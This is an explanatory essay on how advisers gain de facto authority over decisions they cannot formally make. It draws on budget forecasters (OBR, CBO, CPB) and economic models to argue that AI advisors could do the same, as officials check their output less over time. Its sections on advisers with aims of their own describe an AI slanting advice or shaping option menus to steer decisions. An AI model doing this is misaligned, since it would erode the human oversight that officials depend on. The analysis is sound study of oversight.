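# How AI Advisors Could Acquire De Facto Authority Without Formal Delegation

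## What de facto authority is, and who the budget forecasters are

De facto authority is effective control over a decision by someone who has no formal right to make it. An adviser can gain it when a minister or legislature keeps the power to decide but in practice follows the adviser. Budget forecasters are a well-documented example. These public bodies estimate how policies will affect the public finances but cannot adopt or block any policy themselves. AI systems now supply forecasts and advice too, which raises the question of whether they could gain the same kind of control.

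A British case from March 2025 illustrates the idea on a small scale. Ministers announced cuts to disability and sickness benefits that they expected to save £5bn in 2029-30. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, put the saving at £3.4bn, according to Civil Service World's *Spring Statement*. About a week after the first announcement, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made further cuts. She reduced a planned rise in universal credit, a state benefit, by £1 a week, as the BBC's *Reeves squeezes benefits as 2025 growth forecast halved* (2025) reported. She also froze the benefit's health component in cash terms, having already halved it.

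Under Reeves's own rule, the government's day-to-day budget had to be in surplus in 2029-30. In the autumn the OBR had forecast a surplus of £9.9bn for that year. By March, before any new measures, it was forecasting a deficit of £4.1bn, as Reeves told Parliament in the *Spring Statement 2025 Speech* (2025). The benefit cuts and other savings brought the figure back to exactly £9.9bn, and HM Treasury's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) described the margin as "restored in full". In *Spring Statement 2025*, Paul Johnson (2025), speaking as director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, argued that if halving the payment was right one week, it is hard to see why halving and freezing it was right the next. The OBR's estimate had changed in between, but the OBR had no power over benefits.

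### The vocabulary of a budget forecast

Suppose a government promises to run no deficit four years from now. That promise is its fiscal rule, a numerical limit that a government or legislature sets for itself. Its forecaster expects revenue of 100 and spending of 97 in that year if policy doesn't change. This projection is the baseline, and the margin of 3 by which it meets the rule is the headroom.

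A minister now proposes a childcare grant and expects it to cost 2. The forecaster thinks more families will claim it and estimates the cost, called the score, at 4. The budget would meet the rule with 1 to spare if the minister is right, but would be 1 in deficit if the forecaster is. If the forecaster's estimate is used to judge whether the budget meets the rule, the minister must shrink the grant, find money elsewhere or get the rule changed.

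The baseline can block a proposal just as the score can, even if the forecaster has never looked at the proposal. Suppose the forecaster cuts expected revenue from 100 to 98 because growth looks weaker. Headroom drops from 3 to 1, and the grant no longer fits, even at the minister's own cost estimate. Reeves faced both problems in March 2025. The baseline worsened by £14bn, and then her benefit cuts were scored as saving £1.6bn less than planned.

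Headroom is usually small compared with the receipts and spending that determine it. In the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the government meets its main rule by £15bn. By the end of the forecast, receipts and spending each exceed £1.5 trillion, so an error of about 1% in either would wipe out the headroom.

### How advice comes to bind

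Formal authority is the legal or official right to make a decision. Ministers and Parliament held that right over British benefits throughout. Delegation is the explicit transfer of decision rights to another person or body, and nobody had delegated benefit policy to the OBR. An adviser has de facto authority, which economists call "real authority", when decisions follow its advice even though it has neither formal authority nor delegated power.

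When the law gives an adviser the power to decide, its judgments are no longer advice. Parliament, for example, gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. Robert Chote, the first full-time chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), recalls in *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024) that the apparent success of independent central banks raised interest in creating independent budget bodies. But the OBR received no comparable power, and ministers kept control of taxes and spending.

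Advice can also bind because someone else's rule refers to it. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes the British arrangement. A 2011 Act requires the Treasury to write a charter containing the fiscal rules, and the OBR judges whether the government is meeting them. The OBR did not choose those rules, and successive chancellors have changed them.

There is also deference, where people follow advice out of habit or because departing from it would have bad consequences for them. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's forecaster, described it to British MPs in oral evidence for the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026). Congressional leaders showed this deference by asking him whether they could do something, and he would reply that of course they could, since the choice was theirs.

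Real cases mix rule and deference. The rule meant that Reeves could not leave a forecast deficit of £4.1bn alone, but any surplus would have complied, and she restored the full £9.9bn. If the extra benefit cuts only filled the £1.6bn gap, she would still have had a surplus of a little over £8bn without them. She closed that gap out of deference of some kind, perhaps to financial markets or to the expectation that a chancellor rebuilds whatever margin she has lost. So authority that was never formally delegated usually still has some legal footing. Statute created the OBR and gave it a duty to judge whether the rules are being met, and habits of deference later added to its authority.

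People who have run or overseen these offices tend to reject the idea that they are powerful. Elmendorf thinks the CBO has some influence because people find its estimates credible, but "the decisions lie with others". Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, argued in the committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) that forecasts matter more when chancellors run thin margins, and that this is the chancellors' doing, not overreach by the OBR. Both are right about formal authority and about who is to blame, but an adviser can acquire de facto authority without seeking it. The thin margins Hillier describes help explain how, because a government with little headroom depends far more on its forecaster's next revision than one with ample headroom.

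### Proposing, dropping and persuading

Gatekeeping is influence over which proposals reach a decision and which ones their sponsors drop beforehand. It consists of agenda influence, which affects what people propose, and veto influence, which affects what they abandon. Brendan Mochoruk and Sheiner (2015) describe veto influence in *CBO Scoring of Health Legislation* when they write that an unfavourable CBO score "can be a death blow" to a bill.

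A dispute over the US health reform of 2009 shows both sides. Senators were considering what share of premium income insurers should have to spend on medical care, known as the medical loss ratio. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, started with minimums of 80% for family policies and 75% for individual ones, according to Patrick Appel (2009), in *How Has The Bill Changed?*. Reid then raised the minimum to 90% to compensate for the loss of a government-run insurance option.

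On 13 December the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) responded with a two-page memo, *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios*. The CBO reasoned that a floor most insurers could not easily meet would force them to change how they operate, pay rebates or leave the market. It concluded that a 90% floor, together with the rest of the bill, would leave so little flexibility that private insurance would become "an essentially governmental program". The CBO would then record all payments related to health insurance policies in the federal budget. Floors of 80% for individuals and small groups, and 85% for large groups, would not have that result.

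The Senate's next amendment set the floors at 80% and 85%, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the enacted law did too. Dropping the 90% floor looks like veto influence, and the choice of replacement looks like agenda influence. Other pressures may have pushed the same way, but they would be unlikely to produce the same pair of numbers within days. The CBO conceded that a precise threshold was difficult to set because the ratios fall along a continuum. It also noted that if the bill became law, the White House's budget office would make the final decision on how to record the payments.

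De facto authority differs from persuasion. A senator convinced by evidence that a 90% floor would harm patients has changed their mind about the policy, while one who drops the floor because of its budgetary treatment may still like it. The memo contained no recommendation or judgment on whether the floor was a good idea. Johnson's complaint about the benefit cuts reflects the same distinction, since the policy's size was no longer based on the case for the policy.

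### An observable test

Three measures help show whether an adviser holds de facto authority: how often proposals change between the adviser's first estimate and the formal decision, how often the person with formal authority departs from the advice (an override), and what an override leads to in delay, lost votes, market reaction or embarrassment. Where proposals often change, overrides are rare and each override has serious consequences, the adviser has a good deal of control, whatever its legal position.

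None of these measures is reliable on its own. Proposals may change because their sponsors learned something they wanted to know, which is what advice is for. Overrides may be rare because sponsors have already removed everything the adviser would object to. If overriding the adviser has little downside and still nobody does it, that is probably because they trust the adviser or fail to check its work. That too can amount to effective control, though it should be easier to undo.

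The first measure, agenda influence, is also the hardest to observe. The Congressional Budget Office handles thousands of requests for informal help each year, compared with roughly 1,000 to 1,200 formal cost estimates. It keeps its early estimates confidential until a proposal becomes public, so that members can change the proposal first. Public records will therefore understate the office's agenda influence, perhaps badly.

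The British process is better documented. Before the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury sent the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) a draft package of policies on 25 September and received a forecast that included it on 2 October. The Treasury sent the final version of the measures that could move the economic forecast on 9 October, and its last decisions on 20 October. Ministers thus had time to react to the numbers before publishing anything. The OBR also recorded a small departure from procedure. The government changed one measure after the deadline for certifying costings, so the OBR used the government's own figure and disclosed, in one sentence of a long document, that it had not certified it.

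### The three offices

Congress created the CBO in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget office for figures. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for a four-year term, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. Elmendorf put its staff at more than five times the OBR's, which implies more than 250 people. It serves both parties and works for congressional committees, chiefly the two budget committees. It publishes a ten-year baseline that assumes current laws generally stay in place, and by law it must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. For tax bills it uses estimates from the staff of a separate congressional committee. The CBO makes no policy recommendations and does not enforce budget rules. It describes its cost estimates as "only advisory", and the budget committees decide whether to use them for enforcement.

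The OBR began in 2010 and has had a statutory basis since 2011. The Chancellor appoints the three people who run it, subject to a veto by the Treasury Committee, and Chote put its staff at 50 civil servants. It produces five-year forecasts twice a year, scrutinises and certifies the government's costings, and assesses once a year whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. The government adopts its forecasts as the official ones for the Budget, which is unusual. The Treasury Committee counts only two other such bodies that produce their government's official forecasts, in Belgium and the Netherlands. The OBR is more tightly restricted than the CBO. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains that, under the Act and the charter, it may not examine alternative policies or comment on the merits of the government's own.

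The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) is the oldest of the three. It started work in 1945 under the economist Jan Tinbergen, and a law of April 1947 gave it a formal legal basis, according to a CPB self-assessment (2009). Its Dutch name means "Central Planning Bureau", although it has never done any economic planning. It had 180 staff in the early 2010s, according to MOPACT's *Ministerie van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie*, a profile from a European research project on ageing. The government, parliament and its individual members, trade unions, and employers' federations can all ask it for analysis.

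The Dutch government must use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but it makes its own budget forecast from them. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, told the Treasury Committee that this made her position easier than the OBR's, because the CPB was less obviously responsible for the decisive figure. If spending exceeds its ceiling, the CPB reports the excess and the Council of State judges whether it is acceptable. The CPB also does work that the OBR may not do. It analyses election manifestos for parties that volunteer them, and it publishes booklets of possible policies with their estimated effects, which is a very open form of agenda influence. The CPB is inside the economics ministry. Frits Bos, an economist at the CPB, says this gives it inside information and a part in daily policymaking but makes its independence harder to maintain.

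### AI advisors

An AI advisor is an AI system that supplies forecasts, summaries, options or recommendations to a person who keeps the formal decision. A system that drafts rejections of benefit claims is an advisor even if an official signs them without checking, which is called rubber-stamping, because the official still holds the formal authority. If the system rejects claims with no official involved, it is not an advisor, because somebody has delegated the decision to it.

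Summaries belong in the definition because they can determine which arguments an official considers. An official who reads a two-page summary of four hundred consultation responses will not weigh an objection it omits, and may never learn that anyone raised it.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes how chatbots already fill advisory roles, from assistant to moral advisor. It calls the relationship between a person and such a system "layered" because the company that provides the system also shapes the exchange. If an official takes advice from a chatbot, part of any de facto authority could therefore rest with the provider.

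## Why people who may refuse advice stop checking it

An official who is free to refuse advice still has to decide how much effort to spend checking it. Checking helps only when it turns up something better than the adviser's proposal, and with a good adviser it seldom does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a model on this idea to explain how an official can keep every formal power and still lose most of the control, even when the adviser doesn't deceive her and she isn't lazy.

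### The Aghion–Tirole model

A decision-maker must choose one project or none, and an adviser can propose one. At first all the projects look alike to both of them, and at least one is so harmful that the decision-maker would rather do nothing than pick at random. When they investigate, she has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.

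If the decision-maker becomes informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser prefers. If only the adviser is informed, it proposes its own favourite and she approves, because on average that beats doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The adviser's de facto authority is the probability that it settles the outcome, (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that the adviser is.

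How much she loses by relying on the adviser depends on how closely their aims agree. If her own favourite project is worth B to her, the adviser's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, the congruence parameter, is above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. When they disagree, the adviser's choice is worth nothing to her.

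Her expected payoff is then:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of reaching E

A person who may refuse advice gets a benefit B if she becomes informed. If she stays uninformed, she gets αeB on average, because the adviser has a proposal with probability e and it is worth αB to her. Becoming informed therefore gains her (1 − αe)B, and she keeps checking until the added effort outweighs the added expected benefit. The gain is smaller when the adviser is better informed (higher e) or has aims closer to hers (higher α), so she checks less.

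In this example, B is 1, α is 0.9, and the cost of checking is E²/2. The next unit of checking then costs E, so she stops at E = 1 − αe. We assume e is a fixed property of the adviser, as it might be for software. The table compares a tool that finds the answer half the time with one that finds it 95% of the time.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker is informed (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
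| Adviser's de facto authority, (1 − E)e | 23% | 81% |
| Her preferred project goes ahead | 75% | 88% |
| A project worth nothing to her goes ahead | 2% | 8% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 23% | 4% |

She is right to check less, because the better tool gets her what she wants more often and saves her effort. But worthless projects also get approved almost four times as often. Her chance of noticing when the tool proposes something she would reject falls from 55% to 14.5%.

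### What the example leaves out

In the full model, e is not fixed. An adviser who expects her to overrule it has less reason to investigate, so she gets more effort out of the adviser by checking less. Aghion and Tirole find that firms do best when they overload their managers somewhat, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere. With a software tool, checking less saves her time but doesn't improve the advice, although the tool's developer might respond over time.

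The cost function, E²/2, is also chosen for convenience. Aghion and Tirole assume that the cost of the last bit of certainty is infinite, so nobody is ever sure to become informed. With E²/2, the decision-maker in the example would become informed every time if the adviser were useless. This matters little for the cases in the table.

The timing of her choice matters much more. In the example, she chooses how hard to check before she knows whether the adviser has anything to propose, but an official usually has the AI system's recommendation in front of her already. In that case e drops out of her choice, and in the example she checks at E = 1 − α, or 10%, however often the tool finds an answer. The tool's de facto authority still rises with e, from 45% to 86%, but only because it has something to propose more often. She now checks less when α is higher, meaning she is more confident that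 whatever the tool proposes will suit her.

Aghion and Tirole use this version to study urgency. The sooner a project loses its value, the less carefully she checks it, and if α is high enough, she approves it without checking.

The model also leaves out wrong answers. Its adviser admits when it has learned nothing, but *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) points out that AI output can look competent without being accurate. One repair is to treat confident mistakes as a lower α, since they also reduce the average value of a proposal to her. But she then needs to know how often they occur, which she learns by checking.

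### Advisers with aims of their own

Aghion and Tirole's decision-maker knows how far the adviser's aims differ from hers, but in the basic model the adviser does not slant its reports to exploit the difference. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser that does. In this setting, now called cheap talk, the adviser can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot verify it.

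Suppose a flood defence needs between £0 and £100m, with every amount equally likely, and only the adviser knows the figure. The official wants to spend exactly what it needs, the adviser wants to spend £10m more, and both consider overshooting their target as bad as undershooting it by the same amount. If the official believed exact figures, the adviser would add £10m to each one, so she can't believe them. She can believe the adviser if it reports only whether the need is below or above £30m, and she then spends the midpoint of that range, £15m or £65m. When the need is exactly £30m, the adviser would like to spend £40m, which is equally far from both midpoints. It prefers £15m for lower needs and £65m for higher ones, so it has no reason to lie.

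If the disagreement shrinks to £1m, the adviser can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If it is £25m or more, the adviser can convey nothing useful. Crawford and Sobel prove that, in general, an adviser can convey more information the closer the two parties' preferences are.

An official who knows an adviser's bias isn't misled on average, so a conflict between their aims limits how much authority unverifiable advice can gain. But she may not know the direction of a commercial AI system's bias. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that organisations take on undisclosed value judgements that the vendor has built into a model. Park compared versions of an open model before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards its developer's chosen values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change.

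The problem is smaller when the official can inspect the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where an advisor can withhold information but cannot lie. An AI advisor that links each claim to a document comes somewhat closer to verifiable disclosure, but only if somebody opens the documents, and it can still leave things out.

### Choosing from someone else's menu

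In the Aghion–Tirole model, a decision-maker who becomes informed can see every project, but in practice she may carefully check each option on a list and never learn that a better one was missing.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power comes from writing the proposal. Their example is an American school board that proposes a budget to local voters, who can accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is 80, a board that wants the largest possible budget can propose 120 and win. If the fallback is 50, it can get 150, and if rejection means no money for schools, it can get 200. In every case the voter is fully informed and free to reject the proposal. The board's power comes from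 a bad fallback and the absence of any rival proposal.

The board in that model makes only one offer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the proposer make further offers, each tailored to the policy that earlier votes have left in place. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters see what is going on.

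Park applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain de facto authority even while managers keep the final sign-off. The system's monopoly over options is weaker, because an official can ask for more options, use another system or consult a colleague. But if she refuses the system's list, she often has to do the work herself before a deadline. That is harder if her department has lost the staff who used to draft options, which makes the system's first list harder to refuse.

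### Numbers that are easy to defend

Officials also have to justify their decisions to people who don't know them. *Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996) restates the argument of the 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* that informal know-how works best inside close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal methods suit audiences far outside them. An official can tell a colleague that a figure looks wrong to her, but a legislature or a court will want a reason that doesn't depend on trusting her. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that trust in a number may come more from the needs of experts and their clients than from how reliable the number is.

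This pressure can be added to the version of the worked example in which she has the better tool and investigates before seeing a proposal. If criticism for overriding the tool would hurt her at least as much as the better project would benefit her, she would approve even a proposal she had found to be bad. Checking would then help her only in the 5% of cases where the tool has nothing to propose, so E would drop from 14.5% to 5%.

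Porter's argument fits a published formula better than a chatbot, because it is hard for anyone to inspect how a chatbot reaches an answer. But people also respond to outward signs of rigour. A 2026 review, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describes studies in which users took "incorrect shortcuts", treating a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers also assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. People who rely on such cues may believe they have checked the advice.

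### The case for deferring to a more accurate adviser

If a tool is right more often than an official, following it may seem rational. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the philosophical version of this reasoning, known as the track-record argument. Suppose a tool answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an official answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the tool will be right in 19 of those. If the official knows nothing else about the cases, she will be right most often if she always follows the tool.

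Preemptionism is the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Grundmann defends it in *Preemptive Authority* for laypeople faced with expert judgments. Dellsén reports a related argument by Linda Zagzebski that people who prefer their own conclusions to those of someone equally or more trustworthy are implicitly rating themselves higher without any reason to.

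Scholars disagree about whether this carries over to machines. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise or that their accuracy obliges people to rely on them. Responding to a different critic, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system need not be an expert to be a source of epistemic authority, meaning someone or something whose word deserves special weight. They seem right on this point, since a thermometer has no expertise and people still sensibly trust it over their own skin.

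The track-record argument applies only when a tool has a record on the kind of question at hand, and it supports trust in the tool's accuracy, not its aims. In the model's terms, a high e does not establish a high α. A tool may forecast the savings from a benefit cut better than any minister, but that gives the minister no reason to adopt its recommendation on whether to make the cut.

Lange rejects preemptionism for AI on other grounds. Users may assume that an impressive system has already considered whatever they know, and deferring to an opaque system means giving up their own reasons without getting any from it. Lange would instead have users treat the output as one weighty reason among others. On this view, they should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but hold back when the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, there are signs of bias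 or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they know something the system has probably missed. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify for even this conditional deference.

These exceptions are sensible, but somebody has to notice when one applies. An official can hardly tell that a tool has overlooked an important fact unless she knows the case herself, and the decision-maker in Aghion and Tirole's model has less reason to learn about the case as the tool improves. Lange hopes that conditional deference will keep experts engaged enough to preserve their skills. That hope seems optimistic for an office where checking rarely changes the result and nobody sets aside time for it.

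### When nobody is left to notice an error

Some mistakes become obvious without any checking, as when a weather forecast proves wrong the next day. Others may go unnoticed, such as a summary that omits an important objection, or a wrongly refused benefit claim that the claimant never contests. When mistakes stay hidden like this, users who check less find fewer of them, and can take this as evidence that the tool is reliable.

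In Hila's theoretical model of this loop, users adjust their habits according to their trust in the system, the errors they notice and the burden of checking. Those who mainly want a lot of output tend to settle into accepting it by default. Hila treats the collective result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user saves time by skipping checks but all end up worse off as the shared standard of checking declines.

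Low individual rates of checking do not necessarily lead to that outcome. Suppose ten offices, each with its own decision to make, use the better tool from the worked example, and the tool has the same fault in every office. Each office has only a 14.5% chance of being informed, but if they check independently, there is a 79% chance that at least one is informed and can warn the others.

Now suppose the ten officials sign off on a single decision and split its benefit equally. Aghion and Tirole show that each will then rely on the others to check. With the same costs, each official's chance of being informed falls to about 1.3%, and the chance that at least one is informed is 12%. This is lower than for one official acting alone, so the extra signatures make detection less likely.

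Loss of skill reduces checking further. If years of approving recommendations double the effort needed to check one, the lone official's checking rate halves again, to about 7%. She also has less reason to replace the tool's advice with her own judgment, because her judgment has deteriorated. Deferring can be the sensible choice for her at every stage, even as the office loses the people who could tell whether it still is.

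In the worked example, halving the effort of a check would double the rate of checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) finds that making checks easier is not enough to restore the habit, because people in its simulations still copy colleagues who use AI output unchecked. Making checks visible to colleagues works better. The decline in checking is hard to notice because it is gradual. The simulations hold the AI's quality constant and still need testing against records of real work. The two results differ on whether officials decide to check by weighing the effort against the benefit or by following the people around them, and both probably matter.

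*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recounts a 2020 result by Athey and colleagues: when an AI system frequently makes the decision, workers lose the incentive to gather their own information. If that information is valuable enough, an organisation can do better by leaving decisions with workers, or by investing less in the AI's reliability, even where the AI predicts better than they do.

Leaving the decision with people is not enough to prevent an AI advisor from acquiring de facto authority, since the decision-maker in the worked example had formal authority throughout. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that human approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. The approver must also gain enough from using those powers to make the effort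 worthwhile.

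## How Congress came to write bills around cost estimates

In the Congressional Budget Office's first decade, its estimates could embarrass the sponsor of an expensive bill but had little other effect, because few rules depended on them. Congressional staff now often ask for an estimate before they finish drafting a bill. This change happened in stages. Congress first wanted figures that did not come from the president, then came to trust the office's figures, and later passed deficit laws that attached consequences to them.

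### An office to calculate costs

Before 1974, executive agencies estimated what bills would cost, and their figures tended to depend on whether the president liked the bill. *This Is Why the Congressional Budget Office Was Created* (Waxman, 2017) describes how distrust of these figures grew under Richard Nixon. Nixon also refused to spend money that Congress had approved for programmes he opposed, a practice called impoundment. Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which restricted impoundment, gave each chamber a budget committee and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Nixon signed it in July 1974, a month before he resigned.

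The House and Senate wanted different things from the new office, according to *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce, 2024). Robert Reischauer, a later CBO director, compared the House's idea to a manhole. Congress would lift the cover, drop in a bill, hear grinding noises and get back a piece of paper with the cost on it twenty minutes later. The Senate wanted policy analysis as well. Its candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, became the first director in February 1975. She set up separate staffs for cost estimates and longer studies, and decided that the office would make no recommendations.

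The Act required only an annual report and a five-year cost estimate for each bill that a committee approved. Estimating costs was the inconspicuous job that the House had in mind for the CBO. Yet Joyce, who has written a history of the CBO, thinks this routine work has been by far the office's greatest consistent influence on policy, because it obliged committees to talk to outsiders while drafting bills.

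### Disputes with two presidents

Republicans had reason to be suspicious of Rivlin, who had worked in Democratic administrations. The CBO did little to reassure them when it questioned the budget assumptions of Gerald Ford, a Republican president. They began to change their minds when it criticised the assumptions behind Jimmy Carter's energy plan. Carter was a Democrat, the plan was his main domestic priority, and his party also controlled Congress.

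Ronald Reagan then promised to cut taxes, spend more on defence and balance the budget. The CBO challenged the optimistic economic assumptions that the plan depended on. Joyce suggests the dispute might have gone relatively unnoticed without the promise of a balanced budget, which gave people something to compare the forecast with.

The CBO remained vulnerable even though it had been right about presidents. Philip Rocco, a political scientist writing in The Conversation, says Congress frequently cut the office's budget in the early years, and Reischauer recalled a half-dozen "near-death experiences". Rivlin's successor in 1983, the Republican Rudy Penner, helped the office by keeping her staff and practices, which made it harder to dismiss the CBO as one party's project.

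The CBO's estimates also influenced other people's figures. Former career staff at the White House budget office told Joyce that they used the prospect of a competing CBO number to talk political appointees out of exaggerated claims. By the mid-1990s, politicians were fighting over whose forecast to use. Bill Clinton had promised to use the CBO's assumptions in his first budget, and Republicans later tried to hold him to that because the CBO's gloomier forecast implied larger spending cuts. The disagreement helped cause the government shutdown of 1995–96.

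### Laws that gave estimates consequences

Congress raised the stakes in 1985 with a law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, after its Senate sponsors. It set annual deficit targets that fell to zero by 1991, and it required automatic spending cuts, called sequestration, if the government was going to miss one. Sarin, in *Broken Budgeting*, explains that the test used the average of two deficit projections, one from the CBO and one from the White House budget office. (The Supreme Court struck down part of the mechanism in 1986.)

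Suppose the target was $100 billion, the CBO projected a deficit of $120 billion and the White House projected $104 billion. The average, $112 billion, would trigger cuts. If the White House assumed faster growth and lowered its projection to $80 billion, the average would fall to $100 billion and there would be no cuts. Sarin describes this kind of optimism, along with accounting tricks that eliminated deficits on paper. After the recession of 1990, the formula would have required cuts of 50% for fiscal year 1991, even though many programmes were exempt, and Congress abandoned the approach.

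The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 replaced the targets with two rules. One capped the spending that Congress approves each year. The other, called pay-as-you-go (PAYGO), required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and of new spending on entitlements such as health benefits. The rules now applied to Congress's own decisions, so a deficit that grew because of a recession no longer triggered automatic spending cuts.

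This made each bill's estimate matter far more. The important number under the 1985 law was a projection of the whole deficit, for which no single committee was responsible. PAYGO required a committee that wanted a new benefit to find savings equal to its estimated cost, so an estimate of $8 billion instead of $5 billion meant finding another $3 billion. Rocco dates the habit of seeking unofficial estimates to this period. Reischauer thought PAYGO had an almost "psychological" effect on members, who shelved or heavily revised costly proposals to protect their PAYGO position.

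The rules weakened once the budget went into surplus in 1998. Congress passed large tax cuts in 2001 without offsetting them, and the 1990 Act expired the following year. A new PAYGO law took effect in 2010, but Congress can waive it, as it did for the 2017 tax cuts. Sarin argues that scores stayed central anyway because policymakers had grown used to judging bills by their effect on the deficit, and the public expected them to.

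Habit is only part of the explanation, because some rules survived. The most important concerns reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate so that a simple majority of the Senate can pass a budget bill. Under the Byrd rule, such a bill may not raise deficits in the years after the period it covers, so its sponsors need estimates showing that it complies. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether each provision is allowed, and senators have almost always followed that advice, although it doesn't bind them either.

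### How a bill changes before the vote

In a hypothetical case, a House committee wants Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to provide hearing aids for low-income patients. The committee's chair has promised colleagues that the bill will cost no more than $10 billion over ten years.

The chair's staff email a draft to the CBO. An analyst phones back with a preliminary estimate of $16 billion and explains that the wording would cover many people the committee had not meant to include. The staff correct the wording, and the estimate falls to $13 billion. They then delay the start by a year and make patients pay part of the price, which lowers the estimate to $9.8 billion. The committee approves the bill. The law requires a formal estimate only at this point, and the CBO publishes one of $9.8 billion. When the House votes, members see a bill that costs what its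 sponsor promised, and the $16 billion estimate does not appear in the public record.

The first change was a correction. Joyce notes that a bill's wording often has effects its drafters did not intend, and an analyst who spots this is simply helping them. The later changes altered the policy to meet a limit, which is closer to de facto authority. But the chair chose that limit, and the CBO only estimated whether the bill met it.

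The CBO (2026) gives members preliminary feedback by phone or email when time allows, with priority for committees. Joyce writes that it is not unusual for a committee to change a bill after early analysis shows it would cost more than the committee intended or thought politically acceptable. The National Taxpayers Union (2024), which campaigns for lower taxes, says lawmakers ask for informal estimates to help them get a favourable formal one.

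Most bills never reach the formal estimate stage. Members introduced an average of more than 4,600 bills a year between 1995 and 2009, and committees sent only 531 of those to the full chamber. Joyce counts an average of 618 formal estimates a year from 2000 to 2014 and 668 from 2015 to 2023. He calls this a rise of "roughly 80%", but it is about 8%. The CBO (2024) gives a usual range of 600 to 800. Some other counts range from 1,000 to 1,200, but they may include other kinds of estimate.

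The CBO's informal work seems to have grown. Phillip Swagel, who became CBO director in 2019, told the House Budget Committee that the office spends more and more time on preliminary analysis because legislation has become more complex. If so, more of the CBO's influence now comes at the stage outsiders can least observe.

The last step can also differ from the textbook process. Joyce says Congress increasingly acts on complicated and potentially expensive bills without the formal estimate, as leaders hurry to pass them. Members may therefore know less about the cost of these bills than about the cost of cheaper ones.

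### What the drafters reported

Some of the best evidence on redrafting comes from the congressional staff who do it. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 staff over five months in 2011 and 2012. Most were lawyers who drafted legislation for one of 26 committees or for the professional drafting office in each chamber. Of the 137, 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 for neither party, with 67 in the House and 70 in the Senate. All of them answered the same 171 questions, in person or by phone, and together they added more than 4,000 comments.

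Congress had about 650 lawyers in such posts, so the survey reached roughly a fifth of them. The sample could not be random, because no list shows which staff draft bills and participation was voluntary. Staff who were especially interested in the subject may have been more willing to talk.

The survey was mainly about whether drafters know and use the rules by which courts interpret statutes. Many drafters said other things mattered more, including the budget score. In a second article under the same title, Bressman and Gluck report that the score has "an enormous impact on statutory language". Sarin quotes drafters' comments from that article. One said that "in tax and spending programs you live and die by the score". Another described starting with a number and then having to "work back and retrofit the policy to the score".

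The second comment is more informative because it describes the order in which the work happens. It also comes from someone with direct knowledge, unlike the many general remarks about the CBO's power. Senator Chuck Grassley's line that "CBO is God around here" shows the office's reputation, but not what any estimate changed.

The drafters' comments don't show how many bills changed or by how much. Drafters may also have talked more about scores because deficits were a major concern at the time. The interviews took place soon after Congress had passed a health reform written to meet a deficit target, and around the time of a bitter fight over the federal debt limit.

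### Four bills and what the number changed

Politicians and journalists often say that an estimate killed or saved a bill. A change in the bill's text or in someone's vote is stronger evidence of the estimate's influence if people at the time attributed the change to the estimate. Four well-known cases differ a good deal in how much of this evidence they have.

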